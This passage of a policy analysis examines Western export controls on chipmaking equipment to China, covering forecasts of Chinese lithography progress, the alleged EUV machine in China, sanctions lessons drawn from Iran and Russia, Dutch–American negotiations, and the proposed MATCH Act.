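In July 2026 a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing immersion machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The newspaper's source expected the machine to need more testing and said it was far from matching ASML's. At the end of October Chiu still said the Chinese machines were not ready for production.

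A month before the news, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* had estimated when Chinese chipmakers would use such domestic machines for large-scale commercial production. It drew on ASML's history in two ways.

Their industry method uses the time the whole industry took, which for immersion DUV was 30 years, from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when the Chinese lithography company SMEE was founded, gives 2032, and a later starting point gives 2038. Their product method matches China's best machine to its nearest ASML equivalent, which they date to about 2007, and adds the 8 to 11 years ASML needed from then.

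| Method | Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | EUV for 5 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Product | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

The dates are less precise than they look, because they all depend on one company's history. China could be faster. Its engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, they have recruited former ASML staff, and the forecasters think AI could speed up some of the research. Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. The July news changes the forecast little, because the forecasters already knew of plans for mass production in 2027 and expected the result to suit 28-nanometre chips. They advise tracking how many wafers Chinese factories process on domestic machines. This is sensible, because SMEE has been announcing progress for two decades and has sold very little.

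China also has an EUV prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed it in Shenzhen early that year. At the time of the report, it produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but most industry experts think a fully functional machine could be a decade away.

### The suspected EUV machine

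In June 2026 it emerged that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML executives that the US government believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so ASML argues that nobody could move one unnoticed, let alone run it.

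The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML told American officials it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had ever made, including 26 that customers had retired. In early July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said his government was not investigating the allegation. Lutnick's Commerce Department had published no evidence for it. Some people briefed on it called it "unverified" but "not unfounded".

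It seems very unlikely that a whole EUV machine reached China, but some industry experts think components could have, through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and others bought second-hand. If such parts are behind the allegation, the leak is in the components market, where ASML's list of 340 machines doesn't help.

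If ASML is right, EUV is the clearest success of the allied controls. The Dutch government has withheld the machines from China since 2019, and seven years later China is still trying to build its first working one. The controls on immersion machines are less clearly a success. They came late and left out the model China bought most, and SMIC used the immersion machines it had bought to reach 7 nanometres. Comparing the two somewhat overstates what the controls achieved, because EUV is also far harder to copy.

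### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls say that they push China to build the industry they are supposed to hold back. Fishman partly agrees. He told Shirley that countries insulate themselves once they feel vulnerable, and that this is why China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a domestic chip industry "in response to US export controls". He also expects the scramble for economic security to weaken some of today's chokepoints, although his examples were rare earths and the dollar, not chips.

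CSIS argues that China's push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors came before the controls. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in the technology, and a 2015 roadmap aimed for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without American export controls to prompt it.

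But CSIS concedes that American pressure made a difference. In April 2018 Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The next year the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, from its own staff and its suppliers, to work full-time on removing American technology from its supply chain. YMTC did this because it feared future US controls, though no significant ones applied to it at the time.

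CSIS concludes that nothing Washington could now offer would persuade China to give up, so half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. It points out that research spending by eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew more slowly after 2021, when foreign parts and expertise became harder to get. That evidence is thin, as CSIS acknowledges. Stockpiling of foreign machines might also explain the slowdown, and the figures leave out Huawei, which may be the biggest spender. Gregory Allen, who wrote the paper, has also since called for a law imposing stricter controls on toolmakers.

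The argument is persuasive about the Chinese government, which made its decision long ago, but less so about Chinese factories. As AI Futures Project points out, a factory that can buy an ASML machine has every reason to prefer it, and Chinese chipmakers have shown little interest in domestic lithography. A toolmaker without customers can't learn what goes wrong in real production. Sales of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning machines have already surged as controls pushed factories towards them. A complete allied ban on immersion machines would do the same for lithography, giving Aishengna the customers it lacks, though it would greatly reduce China's chip output in the meantime.

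### The CoCom precedent

A ban meant to last for decades also has to survive changes of government in several countries. The United States and its allies managed this once before with CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which they set up in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It lasted until 1994. CoCom had no founding treaty, but its members agreed on common lists of controlled goods, and any member could block another's request for an exception. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no such veto.

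CoCom's members cooperated best when they feared the same thing. During the Korean War, the United States persuaded its allies to control exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union. Britain came to see this as pointless and costly, and in 1957 it dropped the extra restrictions on China. Most other members did the same, but the United States kept its embargo for more than a decade afterward.

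Enforcement was the other weakness, because each member policed its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public in 1987, when the Soviet Union was already using the machines. Japan tightened its export law that year, and in 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

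Keeping allies aligned is probably harder now than it was during the Cold War. The Soviet Union was a minor customer for most Western companies, so few governments had to give up much to keep their promises.

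## Should Washington persuade its allies or compel them?

When cooperation costs an ally money, Washington can try to persuade the ally's government or threaten the ally's companies. Fishman has studied both approaches, mostly in campaigns that targeted banks.

### Lessons from Iran and Russia

Until 2006, American officials who wanted another country to join a sanctions campaign usually negotiated with its foreign ministry. Fishman told ChinaTalk that Stuart Levey, a senior Treasury official, went directly to the banks instead. Levey's team eventually met the heads of more than 100 banks and showed them declassified intelligence on how Iran was using banks to finance its nuclear programme. Many banks left Iran to protect their reputations. If a bank refused, Levey could threaten its access to the dollar.

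In 2010 Congress gave Levey more leverage by passing a law that required the administration to penalise foreign banks still dealing with Iran. He could now tell a bank in Dubai that American law would force him to act. Washington had tried penalties of this kind in the 1990s but backed down rather than punish the French oil company Total.

Fishman concedes that threatening another country's biggest bank "just feels like mafia diplomacy". He thinks it was tolerable partly because Obama was popular abroad and because a UN resolution had linked Iran's banks and energy sector to its nuclear programme, which let Obama's officials say that international law was on their side. The prospect of a nuclear deal also gave allies a reason to put up with the pressure, though by Fishman's account even the Europeans were reluctant and Washington had to push them.

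The oil sanctions of 2012 gave Iran's customers an incentive to comply too. A country could keep buying Iranian oil if it cut its purchases significantly every six months. Its payments had to stay in a local account, which Iran could use only for trade with that country. Chinese exporters therefore gained when Chinese banks complied. Iran's oil exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day to 1 million in about a year. The chip controls have offered the Netherlands and Japan some exemptions from American rules, but no extra trade.

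Washington spent months in 2014 trying to agree with the Europeans on sanctions against Russia. On 16 July it lost patience and cut several large Russian banks and energy companies off from American capital markets on its own. American bankers complained that their competitors in London and Frankfurt would benefit. The next day Russia's proxies in eastern Ukraine shot down a passenger jet, killing almost 300 people, most of them Dutch. Europe soon went further than the United States had. Fishman thinks Obama deferred too much to the Europeans and should have hit Russia harder.

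The October 2022 controls on China were a similar gamble, since the United States again acted first at its own companies' expense. But no event comparable to the shooting down of the airliner changed European opinion about China, and Washington had to get agreement through ordinary diplomacy.

### A bloc of friendly economies

In his 2026 essay, Fishman advises Washington to coordinate sanctions with the EU and other allies "whenever possible". He thinks American sanctions can be effective without allied help, because the United States controls chokepoints such as the dollar. But he worries that countries will leave the dollar for the euro if only the dollar looks risky. When the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves together in 2022, their currencies all looked equally risky, and over the next three years the dollar gained share in international payments.

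The argument only partly applies to chipmaking equipment. In finance the United States holds the chokepoint and its allies offer the alternative, whereas in lithography the Netherlands and Japan make the machines. But a toolmaker can escape American law by removing American parts from its machines, which is something like a flight from the dollar. ASML would gain from this if the restrictions existed only in American law, but not if Dutch law contained the same ones, because it would still need a Dutch licence. This seems a better reason to want the allies to pass their own rules than the one Fishman gives.

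Fishman also worries about the overuse of economic pressure. Every American president this century has imposed sanctions at roughly twice the rate of the one before, he writes, and much of the world now believes that Washington could eventually use any dependence against anyone. European governments are paying for alternatives to American cloud services even though Washington has never cut them off. Fishman wants Congress to limit the president's power to impose sanctions on treaty allies, which include the Netherlands and Japan. One of his examples is Trump's threat in March 2026 to "cut off all trade" with Spain after it refused to let American forces use its bases during the war with Iran.

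Fishman told ChinaTalk that he expects the world economy to become less interdependent, which could happen in two ways. The United States and its allies could trade more with one another and less with China and Russia, or Washington could penalise "friends and foes alike". The second frightens him more, because states that can't buy the resources they need have sometimes tried to take them by conquest.

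But the essay also warns that "it's rarely wise to ratchet up restrictions incrementally", since the target starts adapting as soon as the first measure takes effect. That advice is hard to reconcile with waiting for allies. The Dutch didn't require licences for the NXT:1980i until September 2024, and Chinese factories bought the machines in large numbers before then. Fishman doesn't say which advice should take priority when the two conflict.

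### Why Biden held back the FDPR

The Biden administration could have used the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to control ASML's sales from the start. The best evidence on why it didn't comes from Dylan, who spent a few weeks researching the negotiations and speaking to former senior American and Dutch officials who took part. He coded their answers and listed every reason for holding back that anyone mentioned.

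The interviews have limits. Dylan quotes the officials anonymously and doesn't say how many he spoke to, so readers can't tell how many of them held a given view. The officials were also looking back on a policy whose drawbacks had since become obvious. And he asked about ASML, so his findings may not apply to Tokyo Electron.

The law apparently allowed Washington to compel its allies. One American official said that using the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) would have been simple and that the administration "just chose not to". Some worried that ASML and others would design American components out of their machines. But the administration held back mainly because Biden had promised to repair America's alliances. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, has said of allies that "you work with them rather than coerce them".

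Another official called the FDPR a "pistol on the table". The Dutch had seen Washington use the rule against Huawei in 2020, so they could guess what might happen if the talks failed. The January 2023 deal is therefore weak evidence that persuasion works without a threat behind it. Japan's exemption from the December 2024 rules suggests that Washington preferred allied controls there too, but it doesn't show why.

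### How much leverage did ASML give the Dutch?

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her government could negotiate as a sovereign state because "the Americans need us too". Dylan concludes that this need gave the Dutch little leverage. None of the former American officials cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the FDPR.

His explanation is that ASML depends on the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source for EUV machines in San Diego, and another subsidiary makes inspection tools in San Jose. ASML's largest research base outside Europe is in Connecticut, and it builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The Dutch could do serious damage by stopping deliveries of EUV machines, but that would ruin ASML's business, and Washington could retaliate in other areas, such as finance or defence.

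Dylan says a middle power has real leverage over a larger country only if the larger country can't replace what the middle power controls, would lose more than the middle power if supplies stopped, and couldn't defeat it by escalating. The first two conditions are close to Fishman's tests for a chokepoint. The Netherlands meets the first with ASML's EUV machines, but probably not the other two.

A weakness in this argument is that most of the American technology Dylan lists is in EUV machines, which China wasn't getting anyway, while the negotiations concerned immersion machines. One of these, the NXT:1980i, evidently had too little controlled American content to exceed the usual 25% threshold. The United States therefore had less control over the machines in dispute than over ASML's newest ones. In practice this may not have mattered much, because ASML could hardly risk its EUV business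 to protect sales of older machines to China.

The officials' silence about retaliation is also only modest evidence, since people who served in an administration may prefer to remember its restraint as a choice. The Dutch did get a timetable that let ASML keep selling for months, and the American rules of December 2024 left direct exports from the Netherlands to Dutch law. Dylan's interviewees credit the Dutch government's small but technically skilled team, its close ties with ASML and the prime minister's personal attention. This suggests that the Dutch could influence the timing and form of the controls, but it is much less likely that they could have refused them.

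### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026 members of Congress proposed to write the threat into law. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April with five cosponsors from each party, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

Under the bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, several US departments would have to identify the machines and Chinese factories it covers within 60 days of its becoming law. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the countries that supply the machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, Commerce would have to extend the FDPR to any foreign-made tool containing American software, technology or components,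 which would include almost every advanced chipmaking tool.

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would cover older lithography machines that can still make AI chips, along with other critical equipment, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The bill also lists components, which matters because China's prototype EUV machine reportedly contains parts from older ASML equipment.

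The MATCH Act's biggest change would be to servicing, which covers repairs, software updates and training (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). American toolmakers can't service restricted machines in China, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the servicing clause the critical part of the bill.

The original bill would have banned servicing outright. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that negotiators had softened this, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools. If officials refuse nearly all applications, as they do for many American exports to advanced Chinese factories, the new version will amount to the same ban.

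### Its route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill, and in July the Senate was preparing to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law than one that needs its own vote.

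In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips. Three conservative groups still pressed House Republican leaders to keep all three in the final defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them. Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days.

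The Dutch government was still trying to stop the MATCH Act. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported on 7 December that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington that week. Prime minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later in the month.

### The arguments over the bill

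The sponsors mainly complain that American companies have given up business in China that allied companies have kept, and the House Select Committee's sales figures support this. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Congressman Baumgartner, Representative Bill Huizenga adds that China is using American and allied machines to modernise its army and pursue dominance in AI. The bill's supporters also expect a servicing ban to have a large effect. CNAS cites experts who think China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without foreign help.

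Jetten has called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said it would harm American interests too. The Dutch government objects to Washington deciding which sales to allow, and to the new limits on servicing. It isn't defending free trade in the main immersion machines in dispute, since it already requires licences for them. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, argues that allies should settle export controls through consultation. A European official said that when the EU complained, the White House replied that the bill was Congress's initiative (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

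That answer was accurate, but it means the Europeans have nobody to bargain with. In 2022 and 2023 they dealt with a president who wanted their agreement and could offer concessions in return.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the law would speed up China's development of competing technology. Zhang (2026) relays his remark from a Reuters report in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable, because a ban would give Chinese lithography companies the customers they lack.

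Estimates of what ASML would lose under the MATCH Act vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. 葉 reports that China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year and that JPMorgan estimates the bill could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. That loss would be serious but would not threaten the company's survival.

Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same rules. Tokyo Electron could lose its advantage over Lam Research. But applying the rules to both Japan and the Netherlands would at least address an old Dutch objection that a Chinese factory turned away by ASML could buy from Nikon.

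American policy on AI chips has made it harder to persuade allies. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, Fishman writes, the Trump administration began easing its limits on Nvidia's chips. It still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, although the company has stopped selling them there. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why ASML should stop repairing machines that make inferior Chinese chips while Washington is willing to license better American ones. The defence bill would partly address this objection by banning sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

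### What Fishman's principles imply

Fishman's essay came out in the same month as the MATCH Act but doesn't mention it, so his view of the bill can only be inferred. His account of Iran offers some support for it. Like the 2010 law that helped Levey, the bill would have Congress require a penalty, which officials could use to make their threats believable. It would also replace a series of small steps with one large one, as Fishman recommends.

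Other parts of his thinking count against the bill, which would impose American law on companies from treaty allies when, by his own account, many governments are already trying to depend less on the United States. His proposed limits on sanctions wouldn't rule it out, since they would apply to the president acting without Congress. But the bill would be hard to reconcile with his hope for a bloc of friendly economies unless the allies adopted the controls themselves before the deadline. On his principles, the best outcome would probably be for the threat alone to lead them to do so.

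The deadline would give Chinese factories advance notice of the FDPR, and they could stock up as they did in late 2023 unless Washington or the allies restricted sales during the talks. If the two periods run one after the other, up to 210 days would pass between the bill becoming law and the FDPR taking effect.
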